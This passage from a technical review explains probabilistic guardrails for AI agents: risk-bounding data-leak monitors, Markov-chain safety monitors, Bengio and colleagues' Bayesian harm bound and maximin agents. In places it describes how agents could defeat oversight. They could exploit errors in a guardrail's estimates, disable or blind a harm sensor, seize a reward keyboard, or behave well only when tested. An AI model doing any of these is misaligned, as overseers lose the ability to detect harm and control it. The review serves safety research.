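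Solko-Breslin and colleagues make the problem smaller by keeping only the probability of each fact and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. For 40 facts, this takes a table with 861 distinct entries. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any Datalog rule can be broken into steps that each combine at most two facts.

The solver then looks for the table that gives the highest risk. It requires the table to be positive semidefinite, a mathematical condition that every table from a real probability distribution meets. This rules out many impossible tables, such as one in which three facts are each true half the time but are mutually exclusive, since their probabilities would add up to 150%.

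Some impossible tables still pass the test. One example is a table in which each of three facts is true half the time and each pair is true together 12.5% of the time. For this table to be correct, exactly one and a half of the three facts would have to be true on every occasion.

The bound is still safe with these extra tables because every real distribution produces a permitted table, so the highest risk among the permitted tables is at least as high as the highest real risk. The faster calculation, called a semidefinite relaxation, therefore blocks every action that the exact calculation would block, and can also block some that the exact calculation would allow.

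### Accuracy, delay and usefulness

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on 197 sequences of terminal commands from a benchmark called Intercode and 377 agent runs from another called ATBench. They compared it with three alternatives: Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlated facts; random sampling that assumes independence; and a monitor that rounds each probability to true or false. These are the Intercode results with a 20% limit on risk:

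| Method | Over-limit actions blocked | Blocked actions that were over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% |
| Sampling with independence | 60.0% | 100% |
| Rounding to true or false | 71.6% | 98.6% |

On ATBench the relaxation also blocked every over-limit action. With an 80% limit, 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. When the researchers declared all the input files in Intercode to be positively correlated, sampling that assumed independence had the opposite problem of blocking too many actions. At the 20% limit it caught every over-limit action, but only 61% of its blocks were correct, compared with 98% for the relaxation.

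The relaxation's average delay was 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. This is fast enough for many tool calls. On six tasks about information leaks in cryptographic software, which involve more facts and known correlations, both methods were fully accurate, but the relaxation took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.33.

These scores measure how well each method reproduces the exact worst-case calculation, not how many real secrets the monitor would protect. In the two agent benchmarks, the researchers generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random. They left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules in total because the exact calculation would have taken too long. Intercode contains no data transfers, so they added one to the end of each sequence.

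The measure of usefulness is also narrow. It is the share of blocked actions that were over the limit, so a monitor could score 100% and still prevent an employee from finishing most tasks. That could easily happen in long runs, because the upper bound on risk tends to rise towards 100% as the agent merges more data. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound is 100%, while the actual risk is 64% if the files are independent. The monitor could ask a person to approve uncertain actions, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests.

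Writing the rules is another obstacle. A command that copies a file has an obvious effect on sensitive data, but agents often write and run their own scripts, and nobody can write rules for those in advance. Even in Intercode, the researchers had to model some commands by hand.

### Learning a Markov chain from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally named Pro2Guard, instead uses the agent's past behaviour to estimate the risk that a run is heading towards an unsafe state. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

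An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. In the stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP except that the agent's choices are already included in the probabilities.

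The software can add one to the count for every transition that the expert considers possible, so that those absent from past runs do not get a probability of zero. This has the same effect as the uniform prior in the corridor example. During a run, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

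Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor almost eliminated unsafe behaviour, mainly by preventing the agent from doing much. At least 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a completed task. Warnings worked better than stopping at 50% for both safety and task completion, but the agent could ignore them. With stored results, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

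They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a 70% threshold, the monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios, in one case 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. With a 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too little time to brake.

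ProbGuard has a theoretical guarantee about the learned probabilities, but the experiments collected too little data for it to apply. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the estimated probability of safety is within ten percentage points of the true value. For driving, a weaker guarantee required 185 to 1,016 runs. It relies on raw counts, which give zero probability to any transition missing from the recorded runs.

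More runs would not help if the states leave out something important, because the chain treats the next state as depending only on the current one. For example, the prediction will be wrong if the agent is more likely to forget the stove after three interruptions and the states do not record interruptions.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a check on this assumption. Its software, TraceToChain, fits a Markov chain to an agent's runs, gives uncertainty intervals for its probabilities, and tests whether the chain reproduces how long the agent takes to succeed. The chains passed this test for all seven agent frameworks tried. This is useful evidence about reliability, but a chain that matches the usual time to success can still be wrong about a rare route to an accident.

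### When the agent or its inputs change

ProbGuard's chain may be out of date as soon as a company replaces the language model inside its agent. The chain's probabilities mix the agent's behaviour with that of its surroundings, so the company would have to collect new runs. ProbGuard does not update the chain during operation, and Wang and colleagues leave this for future work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative that treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices and checks all of them. The result still holds if the model changes, but it may be much more pessimistic.

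Jansen and colleagues' shield doesn't assume how the agent will choose its actions, so a new player can use it in the same maze. But it does assume that the ghosts will behave as they did in the recorded games. If the ghosts learn to work together, the shield's probabilities will be wrong, and treating the danger from each ghost as independent will be a poor assumption.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' rules also apply to any agent, but the error rates depend on the files. Engineers can test a redaction tool on a representative sample and calculate a confidence bound on its failure rate, as with the robot's 300 cleaning attempts. The bound applies only to files like those in the sample, so if the agent starts handling handwritten notes, the real failure rate could be far higher.

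Allowing for every possible correlation does not protect against a wrong error rate. In the example with files A and B, if the redaction tool actually fails 40% of the time instead of 10%, the highest possible risk is 60%, but the monitor still reports 30%. Engineers can enter a range for each probability, as in the interval models for robots, but this works only if the range contains the true value. When the true model is unknown, a guardrail needs a different kind of bound.

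An attacker may also change the inputs deliberately. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for attackers who manipulate the agent through hidden instructions in a document, but they assume that attackers cannot affect how often the detectors and redaction tools fail. They suggest justifying this assumption by giving those tools only trusted inputs or by training them to resist manipulation, but they test neither approach. An agent that reads emails from strangers would have to rely on the training. Jia and Rinard's attacks on verified image classifiers show how an attacker can search for inputs on which a tool fails.

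## A Bayesian upper bound on the probability of harm

Jansen and colleagues' shield needs a model of the ghosts, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor needs the error rates of its detectors. If the model or the error rates are wrong, the check is wrong too. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that a guardrail can put an upper limit on the probability of harm even when it is unclear which of many world models is true. The guardrail uses the most pessimistic model that is still plausible given the evidence. The limit holds with a stated confidence, provided that the true model is among the candidates. They presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

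The reason for setting a separate limit on the probability of harm for each action is that tests before deployment are only spot checks. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that a harmful system may pass them, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Theories, evidence and harm

Bengio and colleagues call each possible world model a theory. A theory gives a probability for every observation the system might make. The guardrail starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, where harm is a binary variable. Designers can define harm with, for example, a fixed list of harmful states or a language model that judges each outcome.

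Suppose a hospital robot wants to take a shortcut along a service corridor, and harm means a collision. The robot has three theories about the corridor:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Busy | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The posterior predictive risk is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.026. A guardrail that compares this average with a 5% limit lets the robot go, even though the risk is 40% if the corridor is busy.

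Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, although only one is right. Their average forecast of harm can be too low, but the most pessimistic forecast can't be lower than the correct one. Always following the most pessimistic member would let one person with an implausible theory veto every action, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each theory is.

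### Independent observations

The easier case is when every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Suppose the theories are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. If no two theories are identical and the prior gives the true one some weight, the true theory's posterior probability almost certainly approaches 100% as data accumulate. This follows from a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949.

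The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. For the shortcut, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.02, so the guardrail picks the busy theory and the bound is 40%. If further evidence moved the posteriors to 97%, 2.9% and 0.1%, the quiet theory would have the largest product and the bound would drop to 0.1%.

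The bound holds once the true theory has the highest posterior. Any theory that gives harm a lower probability than the true theory does then also has a lower posterior, so the product of the two is smaller and the guardrail does not select it. The theory it selects therefore gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory.

The bound is guaranteed only once the true theory has taken the lead. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually takes the lead and keeps it, but they don't prove how soon. If the corridor is really mixed, the 0.1% bound above is wrong, and the operators could not tell from the calculation that they had used it too early.

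How quickly the evidence favours the true theory depends on how much the theories differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth by the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a robot's true collision rate is 1% per crossing and the rate under the rival theory is 2%, the relative entropy is about 0.0031 per crossing. Starting from even odds, the robot would need about 960 crossings to reach odds of 20 to 1.

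### Observations that depend on the agent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because it chooses each action in light of what it has already seen. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory give probabilities for whole sequences of observations. Two theories can then agree about everything so far and disagree about tomorrow, so the posterior of the truth need not approach 100%. What they can prove is that it probably never becomes very small:

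with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × its prior

For example, with three equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the true theory's posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1.7%.

The proof uses the inverse of the truth's posterior, 1 ÷ posterior, which rises when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a sensor fires 10% of the time according to the true theory and 50% of the time according to its only rival, and both start at 50%. The inverse posterior is then 2. If the sensor fires, the posterior of the truth drops to 1/6 and the inverse rises to 6. If it doesn't fire, the posterior rises to about 64% and the inverse falls to about 1.56. The sensor really fires 10% of the time, so the average is

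0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1.556 = 2

which is where it started. This is no accident of the numbers. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives

new inverse = old inverse × (average prediction of all theories) ÷ (prediction of the true theory)

where "prediction" means the probability given in advance to what then happened. To find the expected value, we weight each possible outcome by its true probability. That cancels the true theory's prediction and leaves the average predictions, which add up to 1 over all outcomes. If the other theories allow some outcomes that the true one rules out, the sum is less than 1 and the inverse falls on average.

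A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that the probability of a supermartingale ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, provided it is never negative. For example, a gambler playing a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as the version of Markov's inequality for quantities that change over time. Markov's inequality limits how often a single quantity can far exceed its average. Applying Ville's inequality to the inverse posterior gives the result above.

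Statisticians use the same argument to build confidence sets that remain valid however often they look at the data. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies it to the ratio of prior to posterior at the true parameter. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it for the transition probabilities of an MDP. A guardrail needs sets that remain valid under repeated checks because it checks the posterior before every action, and the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds for only a single check.

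The result is also close to the best possible. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which a particular first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under the rival, and the two theories agree about every later observation. If that first observation occurs, the true theory's posterior probability falls to about δ times its prior (when that prior is small) and stays there.

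### The plausible theories and the harm bound

A guardrail doesn't know which theory is true, but it can keep every theory whose posterior is not too small. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The guardrail keeps the theory in position n if

posterior(n) ≥ α × [posterior(1) + posterior(2) + … + posterior(n)]

The quiet theory always passes because it is the only one in its sum. The mixed theory makes up 0.25/0.95, or 26%, of the sum down to its position, and the busy theory makes up 5%. An α of 0.04 therefore keeps all three theories, and an α of 0.1 drops the busy one.

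Bengio and colleagues' main result is that if α is less than δ × the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The sum in the rule is never more than 1, so the guardrail keeps any theory with a posterior of at least α. With probability 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. The guardrail then always keeps the true theory, so the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is at least the probability that the true theory gives.

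In the shortcut example, a uniform prior gives each theory 1/3, so δ must be greater than 3α.

| Method | Risk compared with the limit | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 2.6% | None |
| Plausible theories, α = 0.04 | 40% | Just under 88% |
| Plausible theories, α = 0.1 | 2% | Just under 70% |

With a 5% limit, the robot stays where it is if α is 0.04 and goes if α is 0.1. The 2% "upper bound" is lower than the average because an α of 0.1 excludes the busy theory, which contributes most of the average. A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory can therefore be less cautious than one that uses the average.

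The guaranteed confidence is the minimum share of possible histories in which the guardrail never drops the true theory. For α = 0.1 it is only 70%, even though an engineer who trusts the prior is 95% sure, given the posteriors in the table, that the true theory is either quiet or mixed. The guarantee is weaker than the engineer's current belief because it has to hold whichever theory is true and over an unlimited time.

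With an uneven prior, the guaranteed confidence depends on which theory is true. Suppose the designers had given the quiet theory a prior of 90%, the mixed one 9% and the busy one 1%. With α = 0.04, the guarantee would be about 96% if the corridor is quiet and 56% if it is mixed. If it is busy, there would be no guarantee, since δ would have to be greater than 4. The protection is weakest against dangers that the designers considered unlikely. The loss is gradual, though. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) describes a similar confidence set, for unknown functions, that changes only slightly when the prior weight on the truth does.

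Bengio and colleagues also give a looser bound that needs no set of plausible theories. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ × the prior of the truth. For the shortcut, it is 0.02/0.04, or 50%, at 88% confidence. At 95% confidence it is 120%, which places no limit on the probability, while the main result gives 40%.

### The exploding bandit

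Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of one point. The agent can see the features but has to infer the hidden list from its rewards. Each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them.

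If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. An arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion 50% of the time it is used, one with an average a point lower does so 16% of the time, and one two points lower about 2%. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate a conflict between safety and a goal such as profit.

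The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. It compared guardrails based on four estimates of harm: the rule for independent data, the plausible set, the posterior average, and the true probability. The guardrail based on the true probability had an unfair advantage because it used the hidden list, which was unavailable to the others. Each guardrail blocked an arm if its estimate was above a limit, and the episode ended if every arm was blocked.

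The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low enough, but not at a limit of 10% per action. The permitted risks add up, as they did for the shielded agents, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. The posterior average also prevented explosions at low limits, but it allowed many at higher limits and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

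The results for the plausible set depended mostly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail kept so many theories that at least one usually predicted danger. It blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it kept little more than the leading theory, rarely blocked an arm and allowed frequent explosions. This earned more reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit, explosions came early enough to reduce it. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible set with a small α, although the bandit's data violate its assumptions.

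In a separate test, an agent picked arms at random while the researchers compared the bound with the true risk. When α was large, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guaranteed frequency is 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90% at α = 0.0001 and falls below zero before α reaches 0.001. But the high overall frequency came mainly from the safer arms. For the most dangerous arms, which had a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk, and the overall frequency doesn't show this.

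Choosing α was hard in this experiment even though the conditions were favourable. The true theory was always on the list, and with only 1,024 theories the agent could calculate every posterior exactly.

The overcaution may not go away with more data. For example, a theory could agree with the truth until next January and then predict a collision on every crossing. No observation made before January can lower its posterior relative to that of the true theory. If α is small enough to keep this theory, the robot will stop working on January 1. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

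### The realizability objection

The bounds require realizability, meaning that the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the online forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, sets out the main objection. To confirm realizability, engineers would have to show that the system can model everything in the world that matters for harm. For a system in open-ended settings, this is much the same as showing that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The draft does not dispute the theorems, and it credits Bengio and colleagues with stating the assumption openly.

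The objection is strong for a general-purpose agent and weaker for a narrow one. In the bandit, the list is complete because the researchers built the bandit from it. For a robot in one corridor, engineers might defend a list of theories about traffic and sensors as they would any other engineering model. A series of events that is very unlikely under every theory is also a sign that the list is incomplete. But data can't show that the list omits a hazard that has never occurred, and nobody can list all the possible worlds of an agent with internet access.

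An almost correct theory can give a temporary guarantee even if the true theory is missing, so the draft goes too far in claiming that the guarantee then fails completely, with no gradual decline. Suppose a robot's theories are collision rates in steps of 0.1 percentage points and the true rate lies between 0.9% and 1.0%, so that no theory is correct. The 1.0% theory slightly overstates the danger, so the bound is at least as high as the true risk while the guardrail keeps this theory. The theory also understates the probability of a safe crossing by a factor of at most about 1.001. Any history of 100 crossings is therefore at most 1.001¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1, times as probable in reality as the theory implies. If the guardrail would have at most a 5% chance of dropping the theory were it exactly true, the chance in reality is at most about 5.5%. This limit rises to about 14% over 1,000 crossings,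 and by 3,000 it is useless because it exceeds 100%. Engineers would also need a reason to believe that an almost correct theory is on the list.

Bengio and colleagues give a partial answer for the case where the true theory is missing. If the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, which are the ones that predict the data best. This may not help, because the best predictor overall can be a poor predictor of harm. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of an accident and, independently, a 50% chance of rain. One theory is right about the rain but puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. Another is right about accidents but puts the chance of rain at 56%. Their relative entropies are about 0.0059 and 0.0073, so in the long run the theory that understates the accident risk a thousandfold gets the higher posterior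 probability.

If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin produces the data and the only theories are two coins with opposite biases. If those biases are 60% and 40% heads, then 100 more heads than tails, an ordinary result after 10,000 tosses, gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for the 60% coin. After more tosses, the odds will almost certainly favor the 40% coin just as strongly, and the posterior will keep swinging between the two forever. If the theories also disagree about whether an action is harmful, the guardrail will alternate between allowing and blocking it.

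Another suggestion is to derive bounds from partial theories, which resemble the scenarios people imagine going wrong before they make a risky decision. A partial theory could describe how a forklift might come round a corner without modelling the rest of the warehouse. Bengio and colleagues hope this would remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything, but they have not proved such a bound.

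Later work deals with the assumption in different ways. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) states its guarantee relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. Other researchers have developed decision rules that cover a whole set of possible worlds and do not need the true one to be on a list.

### Infinitely many theories

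The condition on α also creates a problem for ordinary statistical models. In the first corridor example, the collision rate could be any number between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many such numbers (no numbered list can include them all), and the uniform prior gives each one a probability of zero. Since α would have to be less than δ × 0, the theorem does not apply.

For models with a fixed number of smoothly varying parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior concentrates around the true parameter values, and how fast. A harm bound based on this result would also require the probability of harm to change little between neighbouring values. With more general uncountable sets of hypotheses, the posterior may not concentrate on the true hypothesis even when the set includes it, and Bengio and colleagues call characterising when it does a delicate problem.

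Engineers can avoid an uncountable set of theories by using a grid, as in the robot example. A finer grid contains a theory closer to the truth but gives each theory less prior weight. With 1,000 equally likely rates, 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. The guardrail must then account for theories with very little support.

The broadest countable list contains roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a prior over such a list, in which an environment with a description n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ. This prior makes realizability much easier to accept, since it requires only that some program describes the world. But if the true environment takes even 100 bits to describe, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then have to account for an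 enormous number of strange theories, a few of which would predict disaster from almost any action. The paper's first theorem also depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

### Computing the bound

The theorems in Bengio and colleagues' paper assume that the "oracle" in its title supplies the posterior. Computing that posterior is a large practical problem. In the bandit, the agent could update the probabilities of all 1,024 theories at each step. With 30 features instead of ten, there would be more than a billion theories, and a realistic world model would have far more possibilities than anyone could list.

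Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, in which a neural network is trained in advance to estimate posteriors quickly when the agent proposes an action. Researchers have already used this for small causal models and for some hard inference problems in language models. The guardrail must also search for the most pessimistic plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest similar methods for this search, but warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

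Bengio finds it encouraging that more computing power can bring these estimates closer to the true posterior even without more data. The growth in computing that makes AI systems more dangerous could therefore also make the guardrail more accurate. However, more computing power cannot add a theory that is missing from the list.

Small errors in the estimates can greatly change the bound. In the shortcut example with α = 0.04, suppose the network estimates the posterior of the busy theory at 3.5% when the correct value is 5%. The guardrail drops the theory, and the bound falls from 40% to 2%. Lowering α leaves a margin for such errors, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious about everything else.

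Errors that the agent learns to exploit may be a bigger worry than random ones. If the agent gets more reward from actions that the guardrail permits, training may teach it to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent an agent from learning such loopholes, but leave the question open.

### Tampering with the record of harm

The guardrail learns about harm from records that an agent might interfere with, such as a collision sensor's log. Bengio and colleagues analyse this with two theories that make the same predictions about everything except the harm variable. In the first, which we can call the occurrence theory, this variable is 1 when harm has occurred. In the second, the record theory, it is 1 when the system has recorded harm.

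As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Correct records, however many there are, therefore give the guardrail no evidence that what matters is the people in the corridor rather than the log.

If the robot disables the sensor and then hits someone, the log shows no collision. Suppose the two theories start with equal posteriors, and the record theory predicts this blank entry with certainty while the occurrence theory gives it a probability of 10%. The occurrence theory's posterior then drops from 50% to about 9%, and after three such collisions it is 0.1%. The guardrail now assigns nearly all its probability to the record theory, under which hiding a collision is as good as avoiding one. The harm bound offers no protection at this stage, because the data no longer come from the occurrence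 theory.

Bengio and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to prevent the first act of tampering. Before any tampering, a guardrail with a small enough α very probably keeps both theories and uses the higher of their probabilities of harm. If disabling the sensor is itself a harm under the occurrence theory, the guardrail can block the robot before it does so. This works only if the occurrence theory is on the list from the start and predicts the tampering from the proposed action alone. A robot that finds an unfamiliar way to blind its sensor, such as parking where the sun shines straight into the camera, could corrupt the evidence before any theory on the list predicts the tampering.

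## Agents that plan for a set of possible worlds

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses a pessimistic theory to block actions that an agent proposes. An agent can also use pessimism to choose its own plans, by following a rule that decision theorists call maximin. It compares plans across several world models and picks the plan whose worst result is best, instead of maximising its average reward under one posterior.

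Two research programmes have built agents around maximin to solve different problems, and neither solves the other's. Marcus Hutter and Michael Cohen, a co-author of the guardrail paper, wanted an agent that avoids disasters its designers never thought of. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel wanted an agent that copes when the true world is not among its hypotheses.

### The worst of the most probable models

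The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts with a countable list of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan with the highest value.

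In the hospital robot example, the posterior is 70% for the quiet theory, 25% for the mixed one and 5% for the busy one. Under these theories, the probability of a collision on the shortcut is 0.1%, 2% and 40% respectively. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 without a collision and 0 with one, and a slower route with no risk is worth 0.9.

| Rule | Value of the shortcut | Value of the slow route | Choice |
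|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.974 | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| Maximin, β = 94% | 0.98 | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| Maximin, β = 95% | 0.6 | 0.9 | Slow route |

The quiet and mixed theories add up to exactly 95%, which exceeds 94% but not 95%. At the 95% setting, the agent also has to consider the busy theory, which changes the route.

An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount.

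Suppose the slow route is closed, so the robot's best worst-case value is 0.6, and the sampled mentor would achieve 0.95. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the robot asks for help with probability (0.95 − 0.6)/2, or 17.5%. If its own worst-case value is zero, it always asks for help.

### Unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened yet, such as a kind of accident nobody has described. With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time:

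probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × prior of the true model)

The number c comes from the proof, which uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. The second model's prior is c times the true model's prior.

Before the event, the twin and the true model fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at c. The true model's posterior probably never falls very far, by the same supermartingale argument that supports the guardrail's bound, so the twin's posterior also stays above some minimum. If 1 − β is smaller than that minimum, the agent cannot leave the twin out of its set of possible worlds. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds an action with a higher worst-case value or calls the mentor.

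If the true model has a prior of 1% and c is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If that raised the true model's posterior to 50%, a β of 99.75% would be enough.

The theorem assumes that the list contains the true world and every world model that runs within some limit on time and memory. It also assumes that a program within a related limit could recognise the event from the history and the proposed action. The result is attractive because nobody has to write that program. But designers who cannot describe an event cannot calculate its c either, so they can't use the formula to find a high enough β. The theorem also doesn't cover a second occurrence, because if the mentor causes the event once, that refutes the twin and removes the protection.

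Cohen and Hutter extend the idea informally to an agent that could seize the keyboard on which an operator types its reward. If the agent keeps both the theory that reward is whatever someone types and the theory that reward is the operator's satisfaction, seizing the keyboard looks bad under the second. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this argument is conclusive. It resembles the guardrail's defence against a robot that disables its collision sensor.

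A second theorem shows that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's if the mentor's true policy is also on the agent's list of mentor models and real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. Under the same conditions, the probability that the agent asks for help approaches zero. In one example, the agent does better than a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, because the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

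Neither result comes with a rate, so "eventually" could be a very long time. Cohen and Hutter explain that no agent can have a bound on its total losses in fully general environments, because a single wrong move may lead into a trap it can't escape.

### Why the agent cannot run as defined

If the list of models is infinite, calculating the posterior exactly means summing infinitely many terms. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm that examines models until it has found the ones it needs. It then goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before and the designers accept an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that horizon is 459 steps. With just eight possible combinations per step, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ sequences.

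Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal and hope that practical approximations will keep its properties, but they have not shown that any does.

### Learning part of the truth

Cohen and Hutter can make realizability plausible by listing every computable world, but an agent with limited computing power cannot use such a list. Its hypotheses must all be simpler than the agent, so none can fully describe a world that contains the agent and much else.

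The problem is especially clear when agents learn about each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may not belong to that class. If both players use such a strategy, both assumptions are false.

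Ordinary Bayesian learning can fail badly in this situation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, when it lands in runs of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 tosses the learner puts the chance of heads at two thirds, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. More data do not help, because each run is twice as long as the last.

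Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. For a single coin, a credal set is a range for the probability of heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The interval Markov models used for robots attach a simple credal set of this kind to each state.

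In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explains the idea with an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is predictable. For example, the even-numbered bits might all be 0, while the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern the agent could compute. The hypothesis "all even-numbered bits are 0" is then the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd-numbered ones.

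Now let the agent stake $1 on each bit at even odds, or pass. The value of a bet is its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set:

- On an even bit, betting on 0 wins $1 under every distribution in the set.
- On an odd bit, either bet loses $1 under some distribution, while passing is worth $0.

The maximin agent bets on the even bits, passes on the odd ones and makes $50 from 100 bits, whatever the odd bits are. A Bayesian agent that also knows the even bits assigns a probability to each odd bit. If it always bets on the value it considers more likely, some sequence of odd bits would make it lose every one of those bets, leaving it with a total gain of zero.

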